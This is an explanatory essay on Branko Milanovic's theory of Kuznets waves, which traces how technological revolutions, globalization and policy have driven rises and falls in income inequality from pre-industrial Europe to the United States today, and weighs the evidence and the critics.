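# Branko Milanovic's Kuznets waves: technological revolutions and the rise and fall of inequality

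## What is a Kuznets wave, and do the historical records show one?

Branko Milanovic is an economist at the City University of New York, formerly at the World Bank, best known for measuring inequality across the world. In *Global Inequality* (Harvard University Press, 2016), he proposed that inequality within countries rises and falls repeatedly over the centuries. He calls these movements Kuznets waves or Kuznets cycles, and argues that rich countries have been in the rising phase of one since about 1980.

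Most of the evidence is in Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. Each unit on the scale is called a Gini point. The coefficient is half the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, expressed as a percentage of the mean income. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) reports coefficients for the year 2000 of about 27 for Sweden, 40 for the United States and 57 for South Africa.

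### Kuznets's curve

The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who asked in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955) whether inequality grows or shrinks as a country gets richer. He had usable figures for three countries, and on the whole they pointed to shrinking inequality. In the United States the top 5 percent of families took 31 percent of pre-tax income in 1929 and 20 percent just after the Second World War. In Britain the top 5 percent took 46 percent in 1880 and 24 percent in 1947.

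This puzzled him because he saw two reasons to expect the opposite. The rich did nearly all the saving, so their share of property should have grown. And people were leaving farms, where incomes were low and fairly even, for cities, where incomes were higher and less even.

Moving workers from farming to industry can make inequality rise and then fall, even if pay in each sector stays the same. Suppose everyone on a farm earns 1, everyone in industry earns 3, and *p* is the share of people in industry. Mean income is then 1 + 2*p*. Two people chosen at random work in different sectors with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and their incomes then differ by 2. The Gini is half the average income gap divided by the mean, or 2*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + 2*p*). It is 15 points when a tenth of people work in industry, peaks at about 27 when *p* is near 0.37, and falls to 6 when nine in ten work there. Inequality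 rises at first because a few people move to higher-paid work, then falls as fewer people are left in lower-paid work.

Kuznets's own illustration also allowed for inequality within the farms and within the cities. When he set city incomes at twice farm incomes and assumed the same modest inequality within each sector, the gap between the income shares of the top and bottom fifths rose slightly and then fell. It was 23.7 percentage points with 80 percent of people on farms, 26.1 at 60 percent and 20.2 at 20 percent. When he made the cities more unequal than the farms, which he thought realistic, the poorest fifth's share of income fell throughout the shift to cities, but he could find no such decline in the records.

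So Kuznets concluded that something else had helped poorer city dwellers. He suggested that the growing city-born population could organize and adapt better than new arrivals, and that the urban poor had gained political power, which brought protective laws. He therefore counted legislation among the causes of the fall in inequality. Dorling, in *Review of Branco Milanovic’s Global Inequality*, instead describes the curve as a forecast that inequality falls so long as market forces run freely, which is a common reading.

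Kuznets conjectured that inequality followed a "long swing", widening in England from about 1780 to 1850 and in the United States from about 1840 to 1890, then holding steady for a time, and then narrowing. He admitted that he had no adequate data to check this, and called the paper "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation". Economists turned the conjecture into the Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that inequality first rises and then falls as a country industrializes.

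### Why one curve was not enough

The Kuznets curve described inequality well until about 1980. Inequality then rose again in the United States and Britain, and even in Sweden and Germany, at income levels where it should have stayed low under Kuznets's hypothesis.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen pictured a race in which new technology raises the demand for skilled workers while schooling raises their supply. He expected schooling to win and the extra pay for skill to shrink to nothing, but in most rich countries that extra pay grew. Milanovic also objects, on page 47 of the book, that the race is a description and not a theory, because it gives no way to predict which side will win.

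Milanovic sees the opposite problem in Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty treats rising inequality as the normal condition of capitalism and the fall between 1918 and 1980 as an exception caused by wars, war taxes and socialist politics. This accounts for the twentieth century and the years since, but not for the long rise in Britain and the United States during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Milanovic rejects the possible reply that the earlier rise was simply capitalism in its normal condition, because it implies that inequality rises forever unless war or politics stops it, and he thinks economic forces have also reduced it.

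The British figures support Milanovic against Piketty. By his estimates, the Gini fell from 57 in 1867 to around 50 in 1913, before either world war. But his case against Piketty is weaker than his case against Kuznets. The rise in inequality after 1980 directly contradicts Kuznets, while the disagreement with Piketty is over whether inequality can start to fall without a shock, and the British evidence for that is three estimates spread over half a century.

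Milanovic describes the history of inequality as a series of waves. In one wave, inequality rose to a peak in the nineteenth or early twentieth century, then fell until about 1980. The rise since then is the start of another. A technological revolution, together with trade and policy, sets off each wave. The Industrial Revolution played this role in the earlier wave and information technology in the current one. Milanovic claims on page 50 that the past five hundred years consist of such alternating rises and falls.

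### Waves without growth

Before industrialization average incomes barely changed, so inequality rose and fell with plagues, wars and trade booms rather than with economic development. A plague kills laborers but leaves the land intact, so wages rise, rents fall, and inequality declines. Better-paid families then raise more children, labor becomes plentiful again, and wages sink back toward subsistence. Milanovic treats this Malthusian cycle as a special case of a Kuznets wave, since a flow of gold or a boom in wool could also widen the gap between landlords and laborers with no change in population.

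Milanovic's main example is Spain, where the economic historians Carlos Álvarez-Nogal and Leandro Prados de la Escosura estimated the ratio of land rents to wages, a rough proxy for inequality, from 1326 to 1842. The ratio fell after the plague of the mid-fourteenth century. It fell again from about 1570, while Spain fought the Dutch, the Ottomans and the English and lost its export markets for wool and wine, and once more during the Napoleonic wars. Between these declines it rose as wool and wine production grew and land became more valuable. The same ratio shows no clear pattern when plotted against income per head. In a short column on the book, Milanovic explained that mean income barely changes in a pre-industrial economy, so the waves are visible only when plotted over time. For the period after the Industrial Revolution, he plots them against rising income, as Kuznets would have done.

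The term "Kuznets wave" therefore covers two rather different things. On page 69, Milanovic grants that no systematic forces were at work before industrialization, only accidents.

Later research supports the idea that the plague reduced inequality, at least for wealth. According to a summary on Brewminate, Guido Alfani found in 2021 that wealth inequality in several European states fell steeply in the century after about 1340 and was back at its old level by 1540. In England, the richest tenth held 64 percent of wealth in 1524–25, about the same as two centuries earlier.

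The pattern over the following centuries looks less like a wave. Inequality in the cities of the Low Countries tended weakly upward from 1400 until the Industrial Revolution, and in northern Italian cities it rose after 1500. Alfani found a dip in the town of Ivrea during the plague of 1628–31. But one deep fall followed by some three centuries of mostly rising inequality does not fit regular alternation well, and the historian Jan Luiten van Zanden treated the long rise as a "super Kuznets curve" of its own.

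### How much inequality an economy has room for

Inequality in poor societies also has a ceiling. Milanovic and colleagues call it the inequality possibility frontier, the highest Gini possible if nobody falls below subsistence. They imagine 100 people who each need 10 units to live, one of whom is the elite. If total income is 1,050, the other 99 need 990, so the elite can take at most 60 and the Gini can't exceed 4.7. If total income is 2,000, the elite can take 1,010, which raises the maximum Gini to 49.5.

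If α is mean income as a multiple of subsistence, the maximum Gini approaches 100 × (α − 1)/α as the elite shrinks to a tiny fraction of the population. This is the surplus above subsistence as a percentage of total income. The maximum is 50 when mean income is twice subsistence and 80 when it is five times subsistence.

For 28 pre-industrial societies, from Rome in the year 14 to India in 1947, the three economists found an average Gini of 45.7, compared with 41.1 for the modern countries on roughly the same territory. That difference is slight, but the pre-industrial societies reached about 77 percent of the maximum inequality possible with everyone at or above subsistence, compared with 44 percent for the modern countries. These ratios depend on a guess at subsistence ($300 a year in 1990 prices) and on shaky income estimates. The estimate for India in 1750 is 113 percent of the maximum,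 which no society could sustain for long, and the economists suggest measurement error or actual starvation as possible explanations.

In the theory of Kuznets waves, the frontier explains why industrialization could push inequality up so far. Growth raises the maximum possible inequality. Inequality does not have to reach that maximum, and Milanovic does not claim that it must.

### The modern record

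On page 88 of the book Milanovic sets out the first modern wave, and the start of the next, for six countries.

| Country | Peak Gini | Income per head at peak (1990 dollars) | Trough Gini | Rise since trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 (1933) | 4,800 | 35 (1979) | +8 |
| United Kingdom | 57 (1867) | 3,000 | 27 (1978) | +11 |
| Spain | 55 (1953) | 2,500 | 31 (1985) | +3 |
| Italy | 51 (1861) | 1,500 | 30 (1983) | +5 |
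| Japan | 55 (1937) | 2,300 | 31 (1981) | +1 |
| Netherlands | 61 (1732) | 2,000 | 28 (1982) | +2 |

The records support the fall in inequality most strongly. Every country's inequality fell by between 16 and 33 Gini points while its income per head at least quadrupled, so growth and falling inequality went together for decades. The countries all reached their lowest inequality within seven years of each other, but their peaks are spread over two centuries. Milanovic does not see this spread as a problem, since he says he is not looking for a common date or income level at which inequality turns.

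The evidence for the rise in inequality is patchier. Italy's series begins at its peak, in the year of unification, so it shows no rise. The Dutch peak of 1732 came before the Industrial Revolution, which is supposed to have started the wave, and Milanovic attributes it to property owners' gains in the Dutch Golden Age. Spanish inequality was about as high in 1918 as at its 1953 peak. The American peak of 1933 comes from one estimate that reflects the mass unemployment of the Depression, whereas Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson see a plateau at around 50 points from the late nineteenth century onward.

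Britain is the best example of the rise in inequality that Kuznets described, with a Gini of 45 in 1688, 46 in 1759, 51.5 in 1801 and 57 in 1867. Inequality also rose strongly in Japan from 1895 to the eve of the Second World War. Brazil, which industrialized later, became more unequal until about 1950, and its inequality stayed very high before falling from the late 1990s. Chile went through two full waves between 1850 and 1970, and the historian Javier Rodríguez Weber explains the first by the power of big landowners, copper prices and land won in war. This is good evidence that inequality can rise and fall, but weaker evidence that technology causes the changes.

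The Gini for England in 1688 comes from Gregory King's social table, which lists 31 classes, from paupers to lords, with an estimated headcount and average income for each. A Gini based on class averages misses the inequality inside each class. To put an upper bound on part of this missing inequality, Milanovic and colleagues calculated a second Gini with as much inequality inside the classes as the averages allow, assuming that nobody in a lower class earns more than anybody in a higher one. This raised the Gini only from 44.9 to 45.0, but the assumption that class incomes don't overlap is a strong one. For the early Dutch figures, historians infer incomes from the rents in housing tax records, assuming that richer people lived in more expensive homes.

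Milanovic has since become more explicit about the weaknesses. *Historical social tables* (Erfurth, Gómez León and colleagues, 2026), a February working paper he wrote with three other economists, shows that different choices in building a table can shift the estimated inequality substantially, and that social tables understate inequality by construction. Taken alone, that bias would mean inequality fell further from its nineteenth-century peaks than the book estimates. But Erfurth and colleagues find no comprehensive comparative research on income inequality between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, when the first modern wave should have been peaking. Even for France, Germany and Japan, they say, nobody can date exactly when the leveling after the Second World War reached most workers outside the top tenth.

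The recent figures come from household surveys and are much better, but the size of the latest rise in inequality still depends on the series. For the United States, Milanovic's summary table shows a rise of eight points, based on Census Bureau data that he adjusted for taxes. Elsewhere in the same book, he uses data from the Luxembourg Income Study, which show inequality rising by five points for disposable income, from about 36 to 41, and by eight points for income before taxes and transfers. In Britain, the trend depends on which part of the population is measured. Our World in Data's *How has inequality in the UK changed over the very long run* reports no further increase in inequality across the bulk of the distribution, while the gap between the very top and everyone else kept widening. Milanovic counts rises of one to three points in Japan, the Netherlands and Spain as the start of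 a new wave, though a more cautious reader would call inequality in those countries roughly flat.

### Waves or coin tosses

Even if the numbers are right, the waves could be due to chance. The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro, reviewing the book for Jotwell in July 2016, pointed out that anyone who tosses a coin for long enough will get runs of heads and runs of tails, and could call them waves. On this view a Kuznets wave is an "ex post observation", a label for how things happened to turn out. Shaviro did credit Milanovic with covering far more countries and centuries than Kuznets or Piketty had. But counting waves will not settle the matter, because each rich country offers at most one complete modern wave and part of another, and the troughs fall so close together that they may reflect one worldwide change of conditions rather than six separate turning points.

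The coin-toss comparison would fail if some mechanism reliably made high inequality cause its own decline and low inequality its own rise. An economist who had discussed the book at a launch event considered this possibility in a World Bank blog post, written at Milanovic's urging, and was not convinced. Without such a mechanism, the economist argues, the theory amounts to the statement that inequality rises when the forces pushing it up are stronger and falls when they are weaker. Milanovic made a very similar criticism of Tinbergen's race. The economist also calls Milanovic's links from technology or Chinese competition to wages "well-informed speculation", because he does not isolate the effect of any single cause. The economist concedes that this second criticism applies to nearly all research on why inequality changes.

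Milanovic argues that extreme inequality before 1914 helped cause the First World War, which then leveled incomes, so high inequality contributed to its own decline. If he is right, the downward turn was not just chance. But this argument doesn't explain the upward turn. It is hard to see how low inequality in the 1970s could have produced the microchip, and Milanovic concedes that accidents drove changes in inequality in the centuries before industrialization.

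Peter Turchin, who studies long cycles in history, thinks Milanovic is right that inequality moves in waves, and dismisses Piketty's wars and depressions as a deus ex machina. But he sees a predictable pattern in the pre-industrial past, where Milanovic sees accidents. He traced this pattern through several agrarian states in the book *Secular Cycles*. In Turchin's theory, population growth makes labor cheap and the elite rich and numerous. Members of the elite then fight over too few positions, and the state breaks down, which destroys many fortunes. A war or collapse of that kind would be part of the cycle rather than an accident.

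Turchin's general argument for some such feedback is that states have existed for 5,000 years, and if inequality only ever grew, one person would own everything by now. Something must therefore stop the growth, but it could be a ceiling, such as the inequality possibility frontier, just as well as a cycle. Turchin also says that his pre-industrial data are far less detailed than the data since 1800, so the evidence is weakest for the period in which his theory and Milanovic's differ most.

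## How did information technology raise inequality, on Milanovic's account?

Milanovic's explanation of the rise in inequality since about 1980 starts with the falling price of computers. Employers could buy machines for routine work, meaning tasks that follow fixed steps, such as keeping accounts or booking a hotel room. His examples of workers who lost jobs or wages, on page 110 of the book, are travel agents, hotel clerks, accountants and shop assistants. The same machines made highly skilled workers more productive, so employers wanted more of these workers. Economists call this skill-biased technological change. It widens the gap between high and low wages, but it does not by itself explain the fortunes at the very top.

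Milanovic also points to rents, which are income above what it takes to keep a worker or an asset in its present use, such as the monopoly profit on a new product that nobody else can make yet. On page 103 he locates the rents of the second technological revolution in telecommunications, pharmaceuticals and finance. Some went to technological leaders, and some to people who used political influence to get a monopoly or legal protection. Lobbying takes money, so he does not regard political influence as independent of economic success.

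As evidence for the size of these rents, Milanovic cites the economist James Galbraith's finding that five of the more than 3,000 US counties account for half the increase in American personal income inequality between 1994 and 2006 (p. 115). The five are Manhattan, three counties in and around Silicon Valley (Santa Clara, San Mateo and San Francisco), and King County, which contains Seattle. Milanovic infers that the main winners worked in finance, insurance and information technology, or owned shares in those industries.

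Galbraith and Travis Hale (2004), in *Income Distribution and the Information Technology Bubble*, show how a few counties could account for so much of the rise in inequality. They used the Theil index, a measure of inequality that can be broken down by county. Each county contributes its share of the population, times its average income relative to the national average, times the natural logarithm of that relative income, so counties richer than average add to the index and poorer ones subtract from it. The index rose by 48 percent between 1994 and 2000. Santa Clara County, with 0.6 percent of the population, supplied about a third of that increase. When Galbraith and Hale recalculated the index as if incomes in the four western counties had grown only at the national rate, almost the whole increase disappeared.

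But this index treats everyone in a county as if they earned the county average. Galbraith and Hale warn that inequality inside large metropolitan areas could have kept rising even without the four counties. Galbraith wrote that the between-county component "isn’t all of it, but it isn’t chopped liver, either", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Wisdom from James Galbraith* (2006). Milanovic refers to "personal income inequality", which county averages cannot fully measure. Inequality also grew far from Wall Street and Silicon Valley. Estelle Sommeiller and Mark Price found that it had risen in every US state since the 1970s, according to *A Welcome New Twist on America’s Tax Future*.

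Technology rents are also hard to tell from a stock market bubble. Galbraith and Hale (2009), in *The Evolution of Economic Inequality in the United States, 1969-2007*, found that between-county inequality closely followed the technology-heavy NASDAQ share index from 1992 to 2004, with a one-year lag. Average income in Santa Clara County rose from $29,255 in 1994 to $54,183 in 2000, then fell to $46,569 by 2003.

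The same paper traces the boom's entire rise in pay inequality between industries to twelve industries with 3.8 percent of all workers. Average pay in them grew 58 percent in five years, against 22 percent elsewhere, while their employment grew about half as fast as in the rest of the economy. One would expect large raises with little hiring if insiders were sharing a rent. But the twelve industries include oil extraction, pipelines, utilities and foreign embassies as well as computer makers and internet companies, so new technology can't be the source of all of the rent.

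### Services and unions

Workers moved from farms to factories in the first modern wave and from factories to services in the second. Service jobs range from cleaning to corporate law, so pay varies more than in manufacturing. Milanovic measures this spread with the 90–10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th. In the United States, the ratio was almost the same in both sectors in 1979, but by 2014 it was 5.0 in services and 4.4 in manufacturing.

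The shift from manufacturing to services only loosely parallels Kuznets's shift from farms to cities. In Kuznets's account, cities were more unequal than farms from the start, whereas American services were hardly more unequal than manufacturing in 1979, and the difference grew only afterward. Pay also became more unequal within manufacturing. The move into services may have added to the rise in inequality, but something else must have been widening pay differences in both sectors.

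Service workers are also harder to organize, because they work in smaller and more scattered workplaces and have fewer interests in common. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average share of employees in a union fell from 21 percent in 1999 to 17 percent about a decade and a half later. It fell less in public education and health, where workers still have much in common.

Milanovic connects this decline to rents through a model by the economist Robert Solow, in which labor and capital each receive what they add to output and then bargain over the remaining rent. The world's population has grown by two-thirds since 1980, and China and the former communist countries have joined the global labor market. Owners who could hire elsewhere were better able to keep the rent. In Gawker's interview *Global Inequality Explained by Branko Milanovic*, he added that a larger share of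 income for capital would not raise inequality if everyone owned the same amount of capital. The shift does raise inequality because a small minority owns most of it.

The union figures fit this story only roughly. They begin two decades after inequality started rising, and union density fell especially sharply in Germany, where, by the book's figures, inequality after taxes and transfers rose by only one or two Gini points between 1970 and 2010.

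### Why Milanovic won't separate the causes

Milanovic sorts the causes of the rise into technology, openness (his word for globalization) and policy, or TOP. Ebenstein, Harrison and McMillan argued in 2015 that technology explains American wage inequality better than globalization does, since cheaper machines replaced routine workers and made skilled ones more valuable. Milanovic accepts that this may be so, but replies that the machines were cheap because low-paid workers in China and the rest of Asia built them. Without globalization, far fewer employers would have found it worthwhile to replace a clerk with a computer.

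Wages also influence what gets invented. Milanovic draws on the economic historian Robert Allen, who argued that Britain industrialized first because its labor was expensive, which made it profitable to look for labor-saving machines. The Romans had cheap labor, much of it enslaved, and used an early steam engine as a toy. On this view, the harm information technology did to routine workers was not a coincidence, because it was developed partly in response to high wages. Inventors were looking for ways to do without expensive workers in rich countries, and openness gave them cheap parts.

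In his column on the book, Milanovic calls technology and globalization "practically indissoluble, even if conceptually different". On page 110 of the book, he says that removing either one would eliminate almost all of the increase in wage inequality. As an invented example, suppose the Gini would be 36 with neither force, 37 with only one of them, and 41 with both. Removing either force would then eliminate four points of the five-point rise, so adding their separate effects would give eight points. Milanovic calls the rise "overdetermined" for this reason, and thinks that trying to give each cause its share is futile.

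Milanovic treats changes in policy as largely "endogenous", meaning that they are a response to globalization rather than a separate cause. He reasons that owners can move their capital to countries with lower taxes, which pressures governments to tax capital less. Highly skilled workers can move too.

This makes the account hard to test. If the forces work only in combination, finding a large effect of technology doesn't count against globalization, or vice versa. The cleanest test would be a rich country that adopted computers while staying closed to trade, or opened to trade without computers, but there is no such country. More realistic evidence could come from comparing employers whose machines were made in different countries. If routine workers fell just as far behind where the machines came from high-wage countries, cheap Asian labor would seem less essential than Milanovic believes.

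The available evidence on timing counts against his account, but not decisively. Galbraith and Hale calculated pay inequality between industries, state by state, and found that it rose 61 percent from 1969 to 1982, then stayed flat until 1994. On this measure, much of the increase came before the personal computer was common or China was a large exporter. But inequality among American households rose sharply during the 1980s, as one would expect from his theory.

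### Studies that do separate them

Milanovic reports a 2011 OECD accounting exercise that avoids the problem of combined causes by measuring only how changes in types of income and household contributed to inequality. It covers household inequality in some twenty rich countries from the mid-1980s to 2008. Changes in men's earnings and employment accounted for 60 percent of the increase, and two-thirds of that came from wider gaps in their earnings. Changes in families, including more marriages between people with similar incomes and more young people living alone, accounted for another 22 percent. Women's growing employment reduced inequality by an amount equal to 19 percent of the increase. Nearly 40 percent remained unexplained. The exercise cannot show whether men's earnings diverged because of computers, imports or weaker unions.

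In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale try to isolate automation's effect on inequality. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. This extra pay is also a rent, but it goes to workers. It makes those tasks expensive for employers, and so good candidates for automation. Using US data for 1980 to 2016, they attribute 52 percent of the rise in between-group inequality to automation. Between-group inequality means differences in average pay between groups of workers, such as those with more and less schooling. Lost rents account for a fifth of automation's contribution, or about ten of the 52 percentage points.

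In Milanovic's account, rents mostly enrich innovators and owners. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that technology also widens inequality by destroying the rents of ordinary workers. It narrows differences within the groups most exposed to automation, because the jobs that paid a premium disappear. Their result is good evidence that automation was a major cause of rising inequality, but it covers only gaps between groups and leaves out income from capital, so it does not mean that automation caused half the rise in the Gini. It also does not refute Milanovic's claim about globalization, because if Asian labor made the automation affordable, part of the 52 percent is due to openness as well.

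Martin Ravallion's *Inequality and Globalization* (2018), a review of Milanovic's book and one by François Bourguignon, questions both books' thesis that globalization has been a major driving force of inequality. A summary by the American Economic Association lists new technology, unequal education, deregulation and differences in social welfare policy among the other explanations. Milanovic sees deregulation and welfare policy as partly effects of globalization, so the disagreement is mainly about how much freedom governments had in setting them.

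### Did governments have a choice?

According to the book's figures, the Gini for market income in the United States rose from 42 in 1970 to just over 50 in 2010. Market income is what people receive from work and capital before taxes and benefits. The Gini for disposable income, which is what people have after receiving benefits and paying direct taxes, was about six points lower than the market figure in 1970 and about nine points lower in 2010. Taxes and transfers therefore offset about three points of the rise.

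In Germany market incomes also became much more unequal, but larger transfers held the rise in disposable income inequality to those one or two points. Milanovic concludes that redistribution failed to keep up with the market in either country. That is true, but redistribution still grew, which is odd if globalization was forcing governments to retreat. Part of this growth may have been automatic, since an unchanged system pays more benefits when more people have low earnings. These figures also don't measure the effect of policies that change market incomes themselves, such as minimum wages, union laws or bank deregulation.

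Rich countries bought similar computers and traded in the same world markets, yet by Milanovic's estimates inequality rose far less in the Netherlands and Japan than in Britain and the United States. If policy followed technology and openness, the Netherlands, which depends heavily on trade, should have had one of the larger increases. Milanovic could answer that he calls only *changes* in policy endogenous, and that countries entered the 1980s with very different welfare states. That defense is reasonable, but it implies that politics decides how much of a common shock reaches households.

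A review of the book in Democracy Journal argues that technology and globalization are global, but "politics is local". The reviewer points out that inequality rose in most OECD countries after 1988, and fastest in some of the more equal ones, such as Sweden, which supports Milanovic's view that common forces drove the increase. But some governments resisted the trend more than others. The European Union limited bankers' bonuses and Britain raised its minimum wage substantially, although capital was as mobile as ever. Mapping Ignorance's *Is globalization causing inequality?* (2018), which draws on Ravallion, also argues that progressive taxes, income transfers and minimum wages can coexist with considerable global integration.

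American history offers some support for policy as an independent cause. EARN, a network of research groups that work on state policy, notes that the more equal decades of the mid-twentieth century had a rising minimum wage, low unemployment and widespread collective bargaining. That is a correlation, and strong growth may have helped to produce all of it. Galbraith and Hale found that, after 2003, the armed forces and the federal civil service were among the fifteen industries where pay pulled away from the rest, and that incomes grew quickly around Washington as government spending expanded. This is stronger evidence, because military budgets are hard to describe as a response to computers or mobile capital.

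In Milanovic's history of the earlier wave, politics also affected inequality independently of technology. He writes that property owners accepted the welfare state partly because they feared socialist movements and expropriation (p. 99). If that fear helped to reduce inequality, its fading in the late twentieth century could have helped to raise inequality again, even without a new technology.

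## What would bring the second wave down, and has it turned?

Milanovic divides the forces that lower inequality into benign and malign ones. The malign forces are wars, civil conflict, the collapse of states and epidemics. The benign ones are wider schooling, pressure from unions and socialist parties, aging populations that want pensions and health care, and technology that makes low-skilled workers more productive. A table on page 56 of the book lists only malign forces for societies with stagnant incomes. He argues that benign forces depend on growth, because better schooling, political rights and longer lives came with rising incomes.

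Kuznets explained the twentieth-century fall in inequality almost entirely by benign forces. Milanovic finds this puzzling, because Kuznets worked in an American planning office during the Second World War and must have noticed how taxes, rationing and price controls narrowed income gaps. Piketty attributes the fall mainly to the wars, stressing that they destroyed property and broke up large fortunes, but he treats them as shocks from outside the economy. If he is right, high inequality did not help cause its own decline, and there is no reason to expect the present wave to turn by itself.

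### Did inequality cause the First World War?

Milanovic disagrees with Piketty about what caused the war. On pages 94 to 98 he revives an argument that the English writer John Hobson made in 1902 and that Rosa Luxemburg and Lenin later adapted. The rich saved a large part of their income, while most people were too poor to buy much, so profitable investments at home were scarce and the rich invested abroad. Milanovic writes that this required physical control of foreign territory and the exclusion of rivals, "even at the cost of a war". The great powers competed for colonies and ended up fighting each other. The war destroyed capital and strengthened socialism, and he argues that it also set off the benign changes that followed, such as strong unions and high taxes.

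The economic historian Mark Harrison had already rejected the last step in a column for CEPR (2014), a network of economists. He argued that a handful of people in each country decided on war, and that they were thinking about national power rather than profit. Business interests everywhere favored peace. The German and Austrian leaders feared that their enemies were growing stronger and that waiting would worsen their own chances. If Harrison is right, inequality may have sent capital abroad, but the owners of that capital did not cause the war.

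In *Did inequality cause the First World War?*, the anonymous economic-history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) disputed the earlier steps in the argument. About 80 percent of French and German foreign investment went to Europe, the United States and Latin America, and less than 20 percent of Britain's went to its dependent colonies. French and German banks divided loans to the Balkans and the Ottoman Empire between them, which is hard to reconcile with a fight over investment outlets. Russia, Japan and Italy were expanding their empires while importing more capital than they exported, so they had no surplus savings to invest abroad.

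Milanovic returned to the question in *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism Prior to World War I* (Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu 2017). The three economists concede that colonial assets were small compared with other foreign assets, but argue that empire also protected trade routes and debts owed by independent countries. In their model, investors can earn more abroad than at home, and the total gain grows with the savings of the rich, and therefore with inequality. Armed forces make foreign assets safer, so a government that serves investors keeps adding to its forces until another pound spent on arms protects less than a pound of extra return. More inequality makes protection more valuable, so the country arms more heavily.

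Hauner and colleagues found that the rich held almost all foreign assets, that these assets paid more than similar domestic ones even after adjusting for risk, and that countries with more foreign assets kept larger armies. This argument is more defensible than the one in the book because it no longer depends on investors controlling the places they invest in. But it doesn't answer Harrison's objection, which is about why countries went to war rather than why they armed. Commenting on the dispute in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), the economist Brad DeLong found a version of Hobson's argument "not implausible". In this version, military spending supports employment, so politicians who like armies tend to stay in office. He thought Lenin's and Luxemburg's version very implausible.

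The timing is also a problem. Hauner and colleagues say that inequality in the belligerent countries was at its historical peak before the war, but by the book's own estimates British income inequality had peaked in 1867 and was already several points lower by 1913. Leveling also did not require taking part in the war. In *The Global History of Inequality*, the historian Pim de Zwart points out that unions also grew in countries that stayed out of the fighting, such as Sweden, and that inequality in the West kept falling for decades after 1945. He is arguing mainly against Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which argues that only mass violence reduces inequality substantially, but his point also counts against Milanovic's suggestion that the benign changes might never have happened without the war.

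The wars clearly reduced inequality in the countries that fought them. The evidence that inequality caused the first of them is much weaker, and Milanovic's claim that inequality waves reverse through internal causes depends heavily on that link. He doesn't recommend war as a way to reduce inequality, and he notes that a future war might not reduce it at all, because professional armies involve far fewer people than mass conscription did.

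### Five peaceful ways down

Milanovic lists five benign forces that could end the current rise in inequality in rich countries (pp. 113–116). He calls the exercise speculative and doubts most of them.

The first force that could bring inequality down is progressive politics. Most voters earn less than the average income, and the gap usually widens as inequality grows, so a majority should want higher taxes on the rich. Milanovic says the evidence that voters behave this way is unclear. Capital and skilled people can also move to avoid taxes, and the rich have more money to spend on politics.

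More education would increase the supply of skilled workers and reduce their extra pay. But Americans already average about 13 years of schooling, and Milanovic thinks a higher average is unrealistic. This limit is his own guess, and Switzerland and Britain had already passed it, with 13.7 years in the figures he cites. He also doubts that better teaching can do much, since students differ in aptitude and interest.

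Milanovic is more confident that rents will fade, because competitors eventually catch up with the early innovators and the exceptional profits of Silicon Valley and finance shrink. He does not estimate how long this will take, and it would lower inequality only if new rents did not replace the old ones.

Fourth, wages in China and India could catch up with those in rich countries, which would relieve the pressure on Western workers. This works only if Indonesia, Vietnam, Ethiopia and other poor countries don't take over as the source of cheap labor. Milanovic calls that a big and perhaps unwarranted assumption.

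Finally, technology could start to favor low-skilled workers. As skilled labor becomes more expensive, inventors have more reason to look for ways to produce without it. Milanovic admits that this sounds "somewhat quixotic", since machines have mostly replaced low-skilled workers throughout the history of capitalism. He suggests that employers wanted machines partly because machines don't strike, and that they may care less about this now that organized labor is weak. But strong unions are also one of his benign forces, and by this reasoning they would give employers more reason to replace low-skilled workers with machines.

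In his column on the book he added a possible sixth force, wider ownership of capital, for instance through shares for workers.

### The American "perfect storm"

Milanovic is most pessimistic about the United States, where he sees five developments pushing inequality up (pp. 181–190).

One is a high capital share, meaning the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. Milanovic cites an estimate that it rose from 35 percent in 1980 to more than 40 percent in 2013. Whether it keeps rising depends partly on how easily machines can replace workers. The ratio of capital income to labor income equals capital per worker multiplied by the return on capital relative to the wage. If capital per worker grows by 10 percent and the relative return falls by about 10 percent, the shares stay the same. If machines are good substitutes for workers, the relative return might fall by only 5 percent,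 and capital income would grow by about 5 percent relative to labor income. Weaker unions could also raise the capital share, even with no change in technology.

Capital is also highly concentrated. In 2007 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans owned 38 percent of all stocks, and the wealthiest tenth owned 81 percent. Milanovic puts the Gini for capital income above 90 across the rich countries.

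People with high capital incomes increasingly also have high salaries, a pattern Milanovic later named homoploutia. In the nineteenth century the rich mostly lived off property and workers owned almost nothing. Christoph Lakner and Anthony Atkinson used American tax records to measure how far this had changed. In 1980 someone in the top 1 percent by labor income had just under a 50 percent chance of also being in the top 10 percent by capital income. By 2010, according to the book, the chance was 63 percent. If the two kinds of income were unrelated, it would be 10 percent.

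Milanovic suspects that chief executives and other top earners save much of their pay or receive it in shares, and so come to own a lot of capital. Their children then inherit the assets and get an expensive education. He thinks this kind of inequality is harder to fight politically, because the rich visibly work for some of their money. But across the whole population, the correlation between households' labor and capital incomes rose from about zero in the 1980s to only 0.12, so homoploutia is mainly found at the very top of the income distribution.

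High earners also tend to marry each other. In the 1960s about 40 percent of American women were in the labor force, and many well-paid men had wives with no earnings. By 2010 the figure was 73 percent, and couples with two high salaries were much more common. Milanovic welcomes the social change behind this, but these marriages widen income gaps between households.

The last development is money in politics. Milanovic cites the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the more strongly the richest tenth of Americans felt about an issue, the more politicians responded to them. How strongly the middle class and the poor felt made no difference. Policies that favor the rich then leave them with more money to spend on politics. Money in politics weakens the first of the five benign forces, because voters who want redistribution may not get it.

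### What could count against the forecast

Milanovic predicts that inequality in rich countries will eventually fall, but he gives no date. No future figure can refute this prediction, because the peak may always lie ahead. The first wave is only a rough guide to the timing. He writes on page 92 that its rise and fall took about the same time, and that the fall lasted seventy or eighty years. A second rise of that length would end in the 2050s, though this date is arithmetic on his figures and he does not predict it himself.

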